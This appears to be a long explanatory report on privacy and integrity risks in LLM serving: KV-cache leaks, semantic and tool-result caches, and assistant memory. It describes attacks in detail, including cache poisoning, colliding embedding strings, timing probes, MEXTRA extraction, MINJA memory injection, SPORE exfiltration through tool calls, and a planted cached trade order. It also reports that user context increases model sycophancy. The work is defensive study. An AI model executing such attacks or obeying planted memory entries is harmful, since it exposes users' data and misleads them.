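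On September 9, Cloudflare's status page announced "increased errors" with GLM-5.3. IsDown's *Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors* (2026), a copy of the notice on an outage-tracking site, lists the incident as minor and about six hours long. The notice fairly described the outage, but Digital Matters notes that it didn't mention data exposure. It gave customers no reason to suspect that the model might have shown their prompts to someone else during the previous two weeks.

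Cloudflare published the full explanation on October 26, 47 days after the repair. The SGLang team published its own post the same day, a week after releasing version 0.5.22 with fixes. Publishing the technical details earlier would have allowed anyone who read them to send an over-long prompt to another company's vulnerable server and collect whatever came back.

This reason doesn't apply to the affected customers, whom Cloudflare could have told privately without describing the bug. Digital Matters and Cornelißen point out that the company's post leaves open whether it did. The customers who received the 155 answers should be easy to identify from the length of their prompts. Finding the people whose text leaked is probably much harder, because Cloudflare would have to work out which requests had previously used each page, and a page of keys and values doesn't include the customer's name.

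### Late writes into reassigned memory

While fixing the bug, the SGLang team described a related group of faults, in which one request's data arrives in memory that no longer belongs to that request. Suppose Ann cancels a long request while the prefill machine is still sending her cache. The decode machine frees her pages and gives some of them to Ben's request. Ben's keys and values arrive, and then the last part of Ann's overwrites them, so Ben's answer may draw on Ann's prompt. With RDMA, the prefill machine can write to the decode machine's memory without involving its processor, so no program there can reject the data.

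A "use-after-free" is a bug in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. The SGLang team calls its version, which involves two machines, a "distributed use-after-free". According to Cornelißen, it affects default configurations going back to the 0.4 series of early 2025. Erasing old pages wouldn't prevent it, because Ann's data arrives after Ben has taken over the page. The decode machine has to be certain that no more data is on the way before it lets another request use the memory. The fault can occur even if Ben's prompt isn't unusually long, so a test that concentrated on very long prompts could miss it.

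Cancelled requests had caused a well-known leak at ChatGPT three years earlier, which OpenAI explained in *March 20 ChatGPT outage* (2023). OpenAI cached user data in Redis, a fast in-memory database. Its servers sent many users' queries over shared connections and matched replies to queries by order. If a server cancelled a query after sending it but before reading the reply, a bug in the Redis client library left the reply on the connection, where the next query could receive it. On March 20, 2023, a change at OpenAI caused a surge in cancellations. Some users saw the titles of other people's conversations, and payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period may have been visible to others. ChatGPT's answers were unaffected because the misdirected data went to the website and never entered a prompt, whereas Cloudflare's model received the leftover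 data and wrote its answers from it.

SGLang now has an option, `--disaggregation-enable-kv-checksum`, to detect damaged transfers. A checksum is a short number computed from a larger block of data, and it almost always changes if any of the data does. The decode machine uses it to check that its cache matches the one the prefill machine sent. The option is off by default because it takes extra computation, and it doesn't yet support every model design. If the decode machine compares checksums only once, when the cache arrives, it will miss a stray write that comes later.

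The faults affect operators who run prefill and decode on separate servers and move caches between them with Mooncake, NIXL or MORI. An SGLang server that does both jobs itself doesn't use this transfer path and is not affected. Version 0.5.21 protects installations with Mooncake and NIXL by default, while those with MORI need 0.5.22. The SGLang team scheduled some remaining corrections for 0.5.23 and isn't adding the fixes to older release branches. Version 1.0, released on December 4, builds on the 0.5 series and brings clearer rules for compatibility and upgrades, according to LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026). Operators who upgrade still have to compare the size of the memory pool, which SGLang logs at startup, with the longest prompt they allow.

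## Caches of finished answers and tool results

A semantic cache deliberately gives one user's answer to another whenever their questions look similar enough, whereas Cloudflare's customers saw other people's text because of a bug. If the cache matches two questions by mistake, the user gets the answer to somebody else's question. A prefix-cache hit doesn't carry this risk because it mainly shortens the wait.

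### How GPTCache matches questions

GPTCache, an open-source program from the database company Zilliz, is the semantic cache that researchers test most often. It searches stored questions by embedding, and a second model can then compare the nearest ones with the new question more carefully (Fu and Feng, *GPTCache*, 2023). If the highest score reaches a threshold, GPTCache returns the stored answer. Otherwise the language model answers, and GPTCache saves the new question and answer. In Fu and Feng's setup, a hit took about 0.3 seconds and a call to ChatGPT took about 3 seconds.

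The usual score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings $u$ and $v$, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

By default, GPTCache uses a similarity threshold of 0.8 and holds 1,000 answers, according to *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba offer simplified versions of the same design on their clouds.

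Suppose the law firm uses a legal assistant that keeps one semantic cache for all its customers. A lawyer has asked, "How much notice must the buyer give to end our supply contract?" and the cache holds the answer, "90 days". Three more questions arrive, with invented similarities to the stored one:

| New question | Similarity | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| How early does the buyer have to announce that it's leaving the supply deal? | 0.86 | 90 days |
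| How much notice must the supplier give to end our supply contract? | 0.95 | 30 days |
| The stored question word for word, from another firm with its own contract | 1.00 | 60 days |

At a threshold of 0.8, everyone gets "90 days", which is correct for only one of them, and the other firm receives a term from a contract it has never seen. At 0.97, the other firm still gets the wrong answer. The question about the supplier correctly goes to the model, but so does the rewording, and most of the savings disappear because people seldom repeat a question word for word.

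No threshold can accept the rewording and reject the question about the supplier, because the wrong match has the higher score. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Similarity Is Not Validity* that such pairs are common, because changing one condition can change the answer while barely changing the embedding.

The other firm's perfect score arises because the cache compares only part of the input. Before computing the embedding, GPTCache can shorten a long input to its last words, or a conversation to its last turn. Fu and Feng included this step because a long standard prompt would otherwise make all questions look alike. But if the step removes the contract, two firms' questions about different contracts become identical. This could easily happen in assistants that answer questions about PDF files, a use for which Fu and Feng recommend GPTCache.

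Even a cache that requires identical prompts makes the answer depend on an earlier request, though the user may not mind. If the model would normally choose among ten equally likely wordings, a stored answer makes one of them certain. The total variation distance $\delta$ between the output distributions with and without the stored answer is then 0.9.

### How often the match is wrong

Fu and Feng stored 30,000 questions and sent GPTCache 1,000 queries, each similar in meaning to a stored question. GPTCache found a match for 876 of them, and 39 of those matches (4.5%) were wrong. The test was easy because every query had a suitable match in the store. ChatGPT judged the matches by comparing the questions, without checking whether the stored answer fitted the query. Fu and Feng still concluded that wrong hits would be noticeable and "unacceptable in real production scenarios".

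Real prompts produce far more errors. *Similarity Is Not Validity* reports a replay of three public collections at a threshold of 0.90, in which a hit counted as valid only if the two prompts were labeled equivalent in the collection.

| Collection | Prompts | Share of hits that were invalid |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (questions to chatbots) | 63,796 | 84.2% |
| Search queries | 60,000 | 85.8% |
| Classification tasks | 45,000 | 46.7% |

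The labels may be stricter than some users would be, and how strict a 0.90 threshold is depends on the embedding model. Still, an operator who chose 0.90 to be cautious would have served mostly wrong answers on two of these collections.

Requests that follow a template are especially easy to confuse, because the few words that differ determine the answer. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested shopping instructions that differed in the item and price. Every GPTCache hit was wrong, while a cache that required identical prompts had no hits. The paper's system, GenCache, stores a small program that picks out the details and builds a new answer from them. It answered more than 97% of requests from its cache, with about 2% wrong hits. When the verbs also varied, its hit rate fell to 84% and it made more mistakes.

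A high hit rate can itself be a warning sign. Let $v$ be the share of questions for which the answer the cache would return is correct, and $h$ the share that it answers. Correct hits can't make up more than $v$ of all questions, so

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{hit})\ \ge\ 1-\frac{v}{h}$$

*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the share of a cache's answers that are wrong. For example, if the cache has a suitable answer for 20% of questions but answers 50% of them, at least 60% of its answers are wrong.

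### Finding out what others have asked

A semantic-cache hit saves seconds, so an attacker can detect one without the careful measurements that attacks on prefix caches need. The attacker also doesn't have to guess the victim's exact wording.

Song and colleagues tested this on a chatbot using GPTCache at its default threshold. The victim asked for help planning a meeting about a patient, giving the patient's name and medical condition. The attacker tried to learn whether a particular name and condition had appeared together. In each round, the victim sent one such request and four others, and the attacker then cleared the cache with 1,000 unrelated questions.

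The attack detected 407 of 500 target requests (81.4%) with one probe and 477 (95.4%) with five differently worded probes. The average false-alarm rate for five probes was 5.6%, but half of the requests in that average had nothing to do with the patient or the condition. The rate was 15.2% when the victim had asked about the right patient but a different condition. Suppose the attacker knows that the victim asked about Alice's health and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the condition was heart disease. A positive result from five probes raises that chance to only about 41%.

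Zheng and colleagues attacked a legal advice service that used GPTCache with the threshold set to 0.9. They grouped a collection of 200,000 legal questions and answers by meaning and sent representative questions from each group, looking for a cache hit. The attack recovered the gist of 43% of victims' questions about infringement claims and all of those about traffic accidents, property disputes and resettlement. They tested only about 30 questions in each of 13 areas of law, so the rates for individual areas are rough. As with their attack on the medical form, a hit doesn't identify who asked the question.

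Both attacks use only the response time, but a cache hit also returns the stored answer. That answer may repeat details the attacker hadn't guessed, as it did in the contract example, where the other firm learned of the 90 days.

As a defence, Song and colleagues replace names, contact details and account numbers with placeholders before searching the cache, then put the user's own details back into the answer. This added about 6 milliseconds to a cache hit that took 140 milliseconds. They measured only the delay and did not test whether the attack still worked. A medical condition would probably stay in the text, so an attacker could still learn that somebody had asked about it.

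### Planting answers

Any user can write to a shared semantic cache by asking a question, because the cache stores the model's reply. In the attack that Wu, Wang and colleagues describe, the attacker chooses a question that many people ask, such as whether a child can take aspirin. They send a version with extra text that leads the model to reply that a low dose is safe, although doctors generally advise against giving children aspirin. If this version is close enough to the plain question, the cache returns the planted reply to the next parent who asks, without sending the question to the model. The attacker can check whether the attack worked by asking the plain question.

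The attack succeeded 88% of the time on GPTCache. On the commercial clouds, it succeeded 82% of the time at Amazon, 87% at Alibaba and 89% at Microsoft, although the attackers didn't know which embedding models those companies used. Planted answers expire, by default after ten seconds at Alibaba, so an attacker has to keep replacing them. *Cache Me, Catch You* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a 75% hit rate for planted answers on GPTCache at a threshold of 0.8.

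The planted question can even be about an unrelated subject. Zhang, Liu and colleagues used an automated search to find a string of tokens that, when added to the end of a malicious instruction, moved its embedding close to that of an ordinary question. Such a search would fail against vLLM's hashes, because the smallest change to the input changes the whole hash unpredictably. But a semantic cache needs similar texts to have similar embeddings, so the attacker can tell whether each change brings the text closer to the target.

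When the attackers tested their candidates directly on the target cache, 86.9% of ordinary questions retrieved the planted entry. The rate was 83.1% when they tested most candidates on their own embedding model and used the target only for a final check. Strings made for one embedding model also worked on another in 50 to 87% of cases. Keeping the cache's embedding model secret therefore gives only limited protection.

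### Filtering planted answers or separating users

One defence raises the similarity threshold. Another adds a secret string to every question before computing its embedding. Engineers also call this string a salt, but unlike vLLM's cache salt, it is the same for all users, so it doesn't separate them. *LaCache* (2026) has the model write the first few tokens of a new answer and compares them with the start of the stored answer. An operator can also have a language model judge each match.

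Zhang, Yao and colleagues compared these methods with their own on about 2,400 planted entries, setting each method to reject about 5% of valid hits. For each entry, the attacker had reworded the question to steer the answer, added a false answer to it, or used a colliding string.

| Defence | Blocked: reworded question | Blocked: added false answer | Blocked: colliding string | Added time per hit |
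|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 24% | 37% | 96% | none |
| Secret salt | 38% | 61% | 100% | not given |
| *LaCache* | 39% | 37% | 100% | 109 ms |
| Language model as judge | 72% | 70% | 100% | 4.4 s |
| Deletion check | 82% | 96% | 98% | 0.02 ms |

Colliding strings are easy to block because they look nothing like normal questions, but fluent attacks are much harder to block. A judge that takes 4.4 seconds is slower than the 3-second ChatGPT call that the cache avoided in Fu and Feng's test.

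The salt appears much more effective here than in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, where it reduced the hit rate of colliding strings by at most 21 percentage points. The threshold probably explains most of the difference, since raising it alone blocked 96% of those strings.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues propose a deletion check, which removes parts of the stored question and measures the similarity again. If the stored question is "Can my child take aspirin? Say that a low dose is safe", deleting the second sentence brings it closer to what the parent asked. If the check then finds signs that the deleted words influenced the stored answer, the cache rejects the hit and sends the question to the model. GPTCache can prepare the shortened versions when it stores an entry, so the check needs no model call when a question arrives. An attacker who knew the victim's exact question and designed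 the entry to evade the check still succeeded in 8.7% of attempts, down from 58.7% without the check.

This check is designed to catch planted text and misses most accidental errors. On the LMArena prompts, it rejected only 30.6% of hits, and roughly 78% of the answers the cache still served would have been wrong.

Giving each user a separate cache prevents others from planting answers or probing for questions. It also removes most of the benefit, because one person rarely asks the same thing twice, as Wu, Wang and colleagues note. A cache for each team at the law firm would keep some of that benefit. Under either arrangement, the cache can still return an answer about the buyer when the question is about the supplier.

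A company that mainly wants to answer common questions quickly could fill the cache with answers it has written and checked itself, and add none from users' questions. Some questions would still be matched to the wrong answer, but the cache's contents would no longer depend on what anyone had asked, so the service could be stateless in both content and timing as far as this cache is concerned.

### Reusing the results of tools

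A tool-result cache usually identifies an entry by the tool's name and the arguments of the call:

$$k=H(\text{tool},\ \text{arguments})$$

The cache matches keys exactly, so a request for London's weather doesn't return Lisbon's. But the result may depend on something the key leaves out.

A cache that matches tool calls only by name and arguments can give one user another user's data. Suppose Ann's assistant calls `read_calendar("December 7")`. The calendar service identifies Ann by her login, which isn't among the arguments. When Ben's assistant makes the same call, the cache returns Ann's appointments, and the model uses them to plan Ben's day. Similarly, if a partner at a law firm searches its documents for "merger", a trainee who runs the same search can receive files that the document system would have withheld. Someone who loses access to a file can also keep getting the saved copy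 until it expires.

*Cache Me, Catch You* gives a general rule for avoiding such mistakes: keys for different users or groups must always differ. Adding the user's identity to the key, $k=H(\text{tool},\text{arguments},\text{user})$, keeps Ben from getting Ann's calendar. The service also needs to check permissions on every hit, because a user may have lost access since the result was cached. Public information such as the weather can stay in a shared cache.

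Unlike the keys and values in a prefix cache, tool results go out of date, sometimes because of the agent's own work. If a coding agent runs tests, fixes the bug they reveal and runs the same command again, a cached result will make it look as if the fix failed. A service shouldn't cache the results of tools that perform an action at all, since a hit on "send this email" would return a confirmation without sending anything.

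For information that changes by itself, the cache's lifetime determines how often users get an old copy. Suppose a source changes at random, $\mu$ times an hour on average, and requests arrive evenly over a lifetime of $T$ hours. The share of hits that return an outdated result is

$$1-\frac{1-e^{-\mu T}}{\mu T}$$

If a flight price changes every six hours on average, a cached copy is out of date about 8% of the time with a lifetime of one hour and 75% of the time with a lifetime of one day. An outdated price can also reveal an earlier request. If the assistant quotes Monday's price on Tuesday, somebody must have looked it up before it changed.

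Some agents combine the two kinds of cache, retrieving a tool call and its result when a new question resembles an old one. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested their colliding questions on such a system, the questions retrieved the planted entry 90.6% of the time. The share of tasks in which the agent chose the right tool fell from 93.2% to 8.7%, about what would be expected if it chose correctly only when the cache missed.

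They also tested a trading agent that could place orders. The attacker first got the agent to produce and cache a response containing an order to sell 5,000 shares. When the victim later asked about market news, the cache returned that response, and the agent placed the order from the victim's account. Without the cached response, the agent had answered the same question with cautious advice and made no trade. An operator can prevent this harm by requiring the current user's approval before a cached response triggers any action.

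The savings from caching lookups depend on how often people need the same information. *KGCache* (2026) measured this by caching facts retrieved from a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. The model still wrote each answer. No question in the two test collections appeared twice, so exact matching produced no hits, but matching by similarity found them for up to 8.2% of questions. A hit was up to 18 times as fast as a miss, but the cache made the whole run at most 1.08 times as fast. Answers were not measurably worse at similarity thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95. Real users repeat themselves more than test collections do, and Zheng and colleagues cite an estimate that semantic caches can handle 20 to 30% of queries in production.

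## Assistants that store and retrieve past conversations

A chatbot's memory is meant to change its answers, whereas a cache is meant to save work, and any effect it has on an answer's content is unintended. If a user mentions in March that they can't eat nuts, a recipe they ask for in June should leave nuts out. The service therefore has to store the fact and add it to the June prompt as text.

### ChatGPT's memory from 2024 to 2026

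On February 13, 2024, OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* announced a test of memory with a small share of users, who could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details by itself. Willison's blog post of the same title described how this worked. The system prompt gave the model a tool called "bio", and whatever the model wrote to it appeared in the "model set context" section of the user's later prompts. Saved notes therefore went into later conversations even when they were irrelevant to the question.

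Notes like these go out of date. A note about an upcoming trip to Singapore in July, for example, is wrong by August. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the model wrote such notes only during a conversation, and usually needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember the trip.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reviews a user's past chats and records what may be useful later. OpenAI kept the existing saved notes in use alongside it. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, reported a major upgrade on June 4, 2026. The new version keeps revising a broad summary, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. OpenAI also cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth, which made it practical to offer them dreaming.

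According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory can now draw on past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT searches these sources only when something in them is likely to help with a response. It may also use what it remembers to write web searches, for example by adding the user's city or diet to a search for restaurants.

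The memory summary page that users see leaves out some details, and the list of sources under a response may not show everything that shaped it. A detail missing from both may still be stored in memory.

### How Claude and Gemini differ

Claude's memory used to be a summary of the user's chats that the service updated once a day. As Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes, it is now a list of short files, one per topic, which Claude adds to during conversations. The user can read, edit or delete each file. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics. It never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks.

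Customers on paid plans can also ask Claude to search their old conversations. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* calls this retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for searching a store and adding the results to the prompt. Each search appears in the chat as a tool call.

Gemini first drew on past chats in February 2025, through a feature for paying customers (Citron, 2025, *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*). It now uses them to generate "personalised insights", which may include sensitive information from the chats, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. An optional feature, Personal Intelligence, adds material from Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. For each prompt, Gemini determines whether instructions, past chats or connected apps could help with the answer (Google's *Personal Intelligence*).

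Gemini 3 can read a million tokens at once, but a person's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude, according to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026). The service therefore searches them and condenses the results to fit, which Google calls "context packing". The model can also run further searches for details. To suggest restaurants for a trip, for instance, it may look up the hotel booking and then earlier restaurant reservations.

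### What deletion removes

If a user tells an assistant that they are looking for a new job and later deletes that chat, what happens to the information depends on the service.

| Service | Effect of deleting the chat | What else the user may need to delete |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A separate saved note about the job search can remain | The note, plus any mention in the summary, other chats, files and connected apps |
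| Claude | Memory entries made from the chat remain | The topic file, or the whole memory |
| Gemini | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise answers | Any instruction the user saved separately |

OpenAI may keep logs of deleted notes for up to 30 days. Telling ChatGPT not to mention something again only makes it less likely to come up, because the original source stays in place. Switching memory off doesn't delete past chats. If the user switches it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats.

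Google keeps chats for 18 months by default. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google can keep a copy, unlinked from the user's account, for up to three years after the user deletes the original. Deleting an email from Gmail may take days to affect Gemini's answers.

Claude's older design handled deleted chats better. According to an August 2026 version of Anthropic's help page, its daily summary dropped deleted conversations within 24 hours. The topic files that replaced it are easier to correct, but they remain after the conversations they came from are deleted. Anthropic also changed what happens when a company switches memory off for its staff. In August, this deleted all their entries at once. By November, Anthropic kept the entries on its servers, and employees couldn't view or delete them in their settings while memory was off.

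Complete deletion would have to meet a stricter test, much like Rushby's comparison between a run of a machine and the same run with some actions purged. If $c$ is the deleted conversation, the service should answer every later query as if $c$ had never taken place:

$$P(o\mid x,\ h\text{ with }c\text{ deleted by the user})=P(o\mid x,\ h\text{ without }c)$$

Deleting an individual entry doesn't guarantee that its influence is removed. For example, a background process may have used a user's mention of a job search to decide what else to include in a summary of past conversations, and those choices can remain after the sentence about the job search is deleted.

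### How a search by embedding works

A short list of notes fits into every prompt, but years of conversations don't. A service can store them in a retrieval store and search it by embedding:

1. Split each conversation into passages. An embedding of a whole conversation would blur its subjects together.
2. Compute an embedding for each passage.
3. Store the embedding with the passage's text and details such as its owner and date.
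4. When a new query arrives, compute its embedding with the same model and find the $k$ stored passages with the highest similarity.
5. Insert the text of those passages into the prompt, along with the query.

The system uses the embeddings only for search. The language model receives the retrieved passages as text, so they affect the answer in the same way as anything else in the prompt.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025)) gives a compact notation for the last two steps.

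 For a store $M$ of past queries $q_i$, each with its solution $s_i$, and a similarity score $f$, a new query $q$ retrieves

$$E(q,M)=\{(q_i,s_i): f(q,q_i)\text{ is among the }k\text{ highest}\}$$

and the model's input is the system prompt, then $E(q,M)$, then $q$.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates with no simple meaning. For a small example, suppose there are only three, standing for food, travel and health, and that every embedding has length 1, so that the cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. A user asks, "Can you suggest a restaurant in Lisbon?", with the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0). The store holds four entries:

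| Stored entry | Embedding | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| I love grilled fish | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| My brother is getting married in Lisbon | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 |
| I can't eat nuts | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| I've broken my leg and can't climb stairs | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

With $k=2$, the prompt includes the fish and the wedding. It omits the nut allergy, which matters much more, because that entry ranks third. Raising $k$ to 3 would add the allergy but still leave out the broken leg, even though the user needs a restaurant without stairs. The search measures how closely an entry resembles the question, which often differs from how much it matters to the answer.

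Missed retrievals may explain some of the faults that Google acknowledges in Personal Intelligence. A user who has told Gemini that they don't usually eat steak may get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. A summary included in every prompt avoids this problem for the facts it contains, but it has to leave out most of the history.

### Recovering text from embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, but it can reveal the text it was computed from, so an operator can't safely treat it as anonymous. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues trained a model to guess a text from its embedding. They then computed the embedding of the guess, and the model used the difference between the two embeddings to correct it. After repeated corrections, the method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. It also recovered patients' full names from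 embeddings of clinical notes.

An embedding has plenty of room for a short text. Specifying 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 530 bits, while an embedding with 1,536 four-byte coordinates holds 49,152 bits. Longer passages are harder to recover word for word because the embedding stays the same size.

This attack requires access to the embedding model that produced the numbers. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Different embedding models place texts in similar patterns, much as two maps of a country show the same arrangement of cities even if one is rotated. Their method learns to translate embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one, without needing any text embedded by both. The translated embeddings revealed enough to classify the documents and infer sensitive details about them,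 though this falls short of recovering the exact text.

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes an attack that recovers the main meaning of a text from its embedding. The attack can query the embedding model but no longer needs an inversion model trained specially for it.

Someone who steals a whole retrieval store usually gets the text too, and so doesn't need methods for reconstructing text from embeddings. Those methods matter when an operator encrypts the text but leaves the embeddings readable for searching, or sends the embeddings to an outside database company. They also matter when a service deletes a passage but leaves its embedding, because much of the passage may still be recoverable.

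### Drawing out other users' queries

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep a separate memory for each account. Some specialized agents keep one memory for all their users, because a solution that worked for one person can serve as an example for another. Each user's prompt may then include queries that other people wrote.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* tested MEXTRA, an attack on such stores, against two agents. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, and RAP shops on a simulated retail site. Each used OpenAI's GPT-4o and had a memory of 200 past queries. The attacker could only send queries, which asked the agent to output the past queries it had retrieved from memory. They also specified a form of output that suited the agent's normal work, such as typing the text into the retail site's search box for RAP. When the attack didn't specify a suitable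 form, the number of queries it extracted from RAP fell from 26 to 6.

With 30 attack prompts, MEXTRA extracted 50 different queries from the agent EHRAgent and 26 from the agent RAP. This was nearly all of the 55 and 27 different queries that the agents had retrieved into their own prompts. The attack was limited mainly because many attack prompts retrieved the same entries. An attacker who knew that RAP searched by embedding could retrieve more entries by adding different product categories to the attack prompts. With 50 attack prompts, this raised the number of different entries retrieved from 35 to 84, although the attack failed to extract many of the additional ones.

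The paper concludes that larger memories are riskier, since the same 30 prompts extracted 31 queries from EHRAgent when it stored 50 and 59 when it stored 500. But the share of stored queries that leaked fell from 62% to 12%, so each query was less likely to leak from the larger memory when the number of prompts was fixed. An attacker who can keep sending prompts will reduce that advantage.

### Planting entries through ordinary queries

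A shared memory also lets one user influence another's answers. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that requires no direct access to the database. In one version, the attacker asks a medical agent about patient A and adds a false explanation that leads it to patient B's record. The agent stores the question along with its own mistaken reasoning. The attacker then repeats the process, shortening the explanation each time, because the agent can now copy the mistake from its earlier examples. Eventually the memory contains an ordinary-looking question about A with reasoning that leads to B's record. When a clinician later asks about A, the agent may retrieve this entry and follow it.

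The researchers counted an entry as planted if the agent produced the false reasoning for the attacker's query. They then measured how often the same reasoning appeared in answers to victims' queries.

| Agent | What the attack swapped | Entries planted | Victims' queries affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III records | One patient for another | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, eICU records | One medication for another | 98.5% | 90.0% |
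| RAP with GPT-4 | One product for another | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP with GPT-4o | One product for another | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question-answering agent | The answer to an exam question | 100% | 68.9% |

The average success rates were 98.2% for planting and 76.8% for affecting victims. On queries unrelated to the attack, the medical and shopping agents performed about as well as before, so an operator who checked only their overall accuracy would not have noticed the attack. The question-answering agent's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points.

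These memories were small and new. EHRAgent started with four legitimate entries and the other agents with none, and each test mixed 10 or 15 attack queries with 30 or 50 harmless ones. A busy agent would have far more genuine examples to choose from when filling the few places in each prompt. When the number of harmless queries was increased from 25 to 100, the success rate on patient records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but it stayed above 80% for medications and products. Dong and colleagues suggest that questions about different patients are so similar that the agent retrieves legitimate entries instead of the planted ones.

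*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) followed this up with three other models and the same kind of patient records. The attack was much less effective when the memory already held legitimate entries. MINJA's headline rates are therefore a poor estimate for an established medical agent. They are more relevant to a newly launched agent, or to a subject that few users ask about, where the memory holds few legitimate entries alongside the planted ones.

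Dong and colleagues also cite ChatGPT's setting "Improve the model for everyone" as an example of users sharing their memories. The setting lets OpenAI use chats and memories to improve its models, but it doesn't put one user's memories into a store used to answer other users' prompts. MINJA's results therefore don't apply to ChatGPT's consumer memory.

### Separating users and tracing entries

Giving each user a separate partition of the store prevents both attacks in their basic form. The service searches only entries that belong to the current account, so it never retrieves queries or planted reasoning from another user.

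Filtering stored conversations by owner before searching them prevents one kind of leak between users. Suppose the service instead searches the whole store for the three best matches and then removes those that belong to other people. If two of the three belong to others, the user gets one result instead of three and can infer that somebody else has stored something closely related to the question.

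Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker who takes over the victim's account can still get past a partition. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) presents another way around it, an attack called SPORE that extracts memories through the outside tools an agent calls. The model writes its tool calls from a prompt that contains both the user's retrieved memories and descriptions of the available tools, so a call can carry private memories to whoever runs the tool, without involving any other user's query. SPORE persists in the memory across sessions. It extracted up to 80% of the records with no limit on the number of user requests that could trigger it, and 47% with only 20 such requests. In services with many users, it could also link the records to identities through the login system.

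To limit this damage, a service would have to check the contents of each tool call before sending it. A restaurant search may need the user's city and diet, but not last month's conversation about a job.

Recording where each entry came from helps an operator deal with planted text. The record, often called provenance, can include the account that wrote the entry, the conversation or web page behind it, and the date. After an attack, the operator can use it to find and remove everything the attacker's account contributed. It would also let a service delete notes along with the chat they came from. But provenance doesn't show whether an entry is true, and an entry from a legitimate account may still repeat a false statement from a document.

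Filters that try to recognize malicious entries have had mixed results. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag MINJA's queries. With instructions written for this attack, it caught 131 of 135 queries on patient records but none of the 135 for the shopping agent. With more general instructions, it caught 53 of the 135 shopping queries but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on patient records. The 2026 study scored entries by how trustworthy they appeared, but a strict threshold could reject every entry, while a looser one let subtle attacks through.

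An agent that keeps each user's memory in a separate partition can't reuse other users' solutions. As with a semantic cache, the operator could restore some of that benefit by adding shared entries that staff have written or checked. Here the entries would be worked examples without patients' names.

### How memory changes later answers

An assistant with memory isn't stateless in content, but how much memory changes its answers depends on the question. The total variation distance $\delta$ is at least as large as the change in how often any one type of answer appears. If an assistant suggests a vegetarian dish in 20% of its replies without memory and in 95% with it, $\delta$ is at least 0.75. In the MINJA test on patient records, planted memory entries led the agent to use the attacker's reasoning in 57% of its answers to victims. An agent with a clean memory would hardly ever use that reasoning,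 so $\delta$ averaged at least about 0.57.

OpenAI has published scores for the 2025 and 2026 versions of ChatGPT's memory, which Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* lists. Recall of facts about the user rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy as time passes from 52.2% to 75.1%. All three scores measure whether ChatGPT uses memory where it should, so they don't show how often it brings up a remembered fact where it doesn't belong.

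Google calls that second problem "tunnel vision". A user who likes coffee shops may ask for a trip to Australia and get an itinerary built around coffee. Gemini may also infer from a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets that the user likes heavy metal, when the tickets were a present for a brother. Venkatachary lists these as known faults but doesn't say how often they occur.

*PersistBench* (2026) tested 18 models on cases designed to expose misuse of stored memories. The median model failed 53% of the cases in which it should have left an unrelated memory out of its answer. In cases where a stored memory might lead the model to reinforce the user's biases, the median failure rate was 97%. The cases were deliberately difficult, so failures should be much less common in everyday conversations.

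For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and compared models' answers with and without this context. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Summaries of the user, similar to the profiles that memory features build, produced the largest increases in agreement, including 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effect varied between models. Some became more agreeable even when the context was artificial and unrelated to the user, so part of the increase may come from having a long context. The models moved closer to a user's political or personal views only when they could work out those views from the conversations.

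This kind of influence is harder to notice than a forgotten allergy or too many coffee shops. A user who asks whether to leave their job can see if the answer mentions last month's complaints about the manager. But to find out whether those complaints made the model more willing to agree, they would have to ask the same question again with memory switched off and compare the answers.

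## Services that promise to keep nothing
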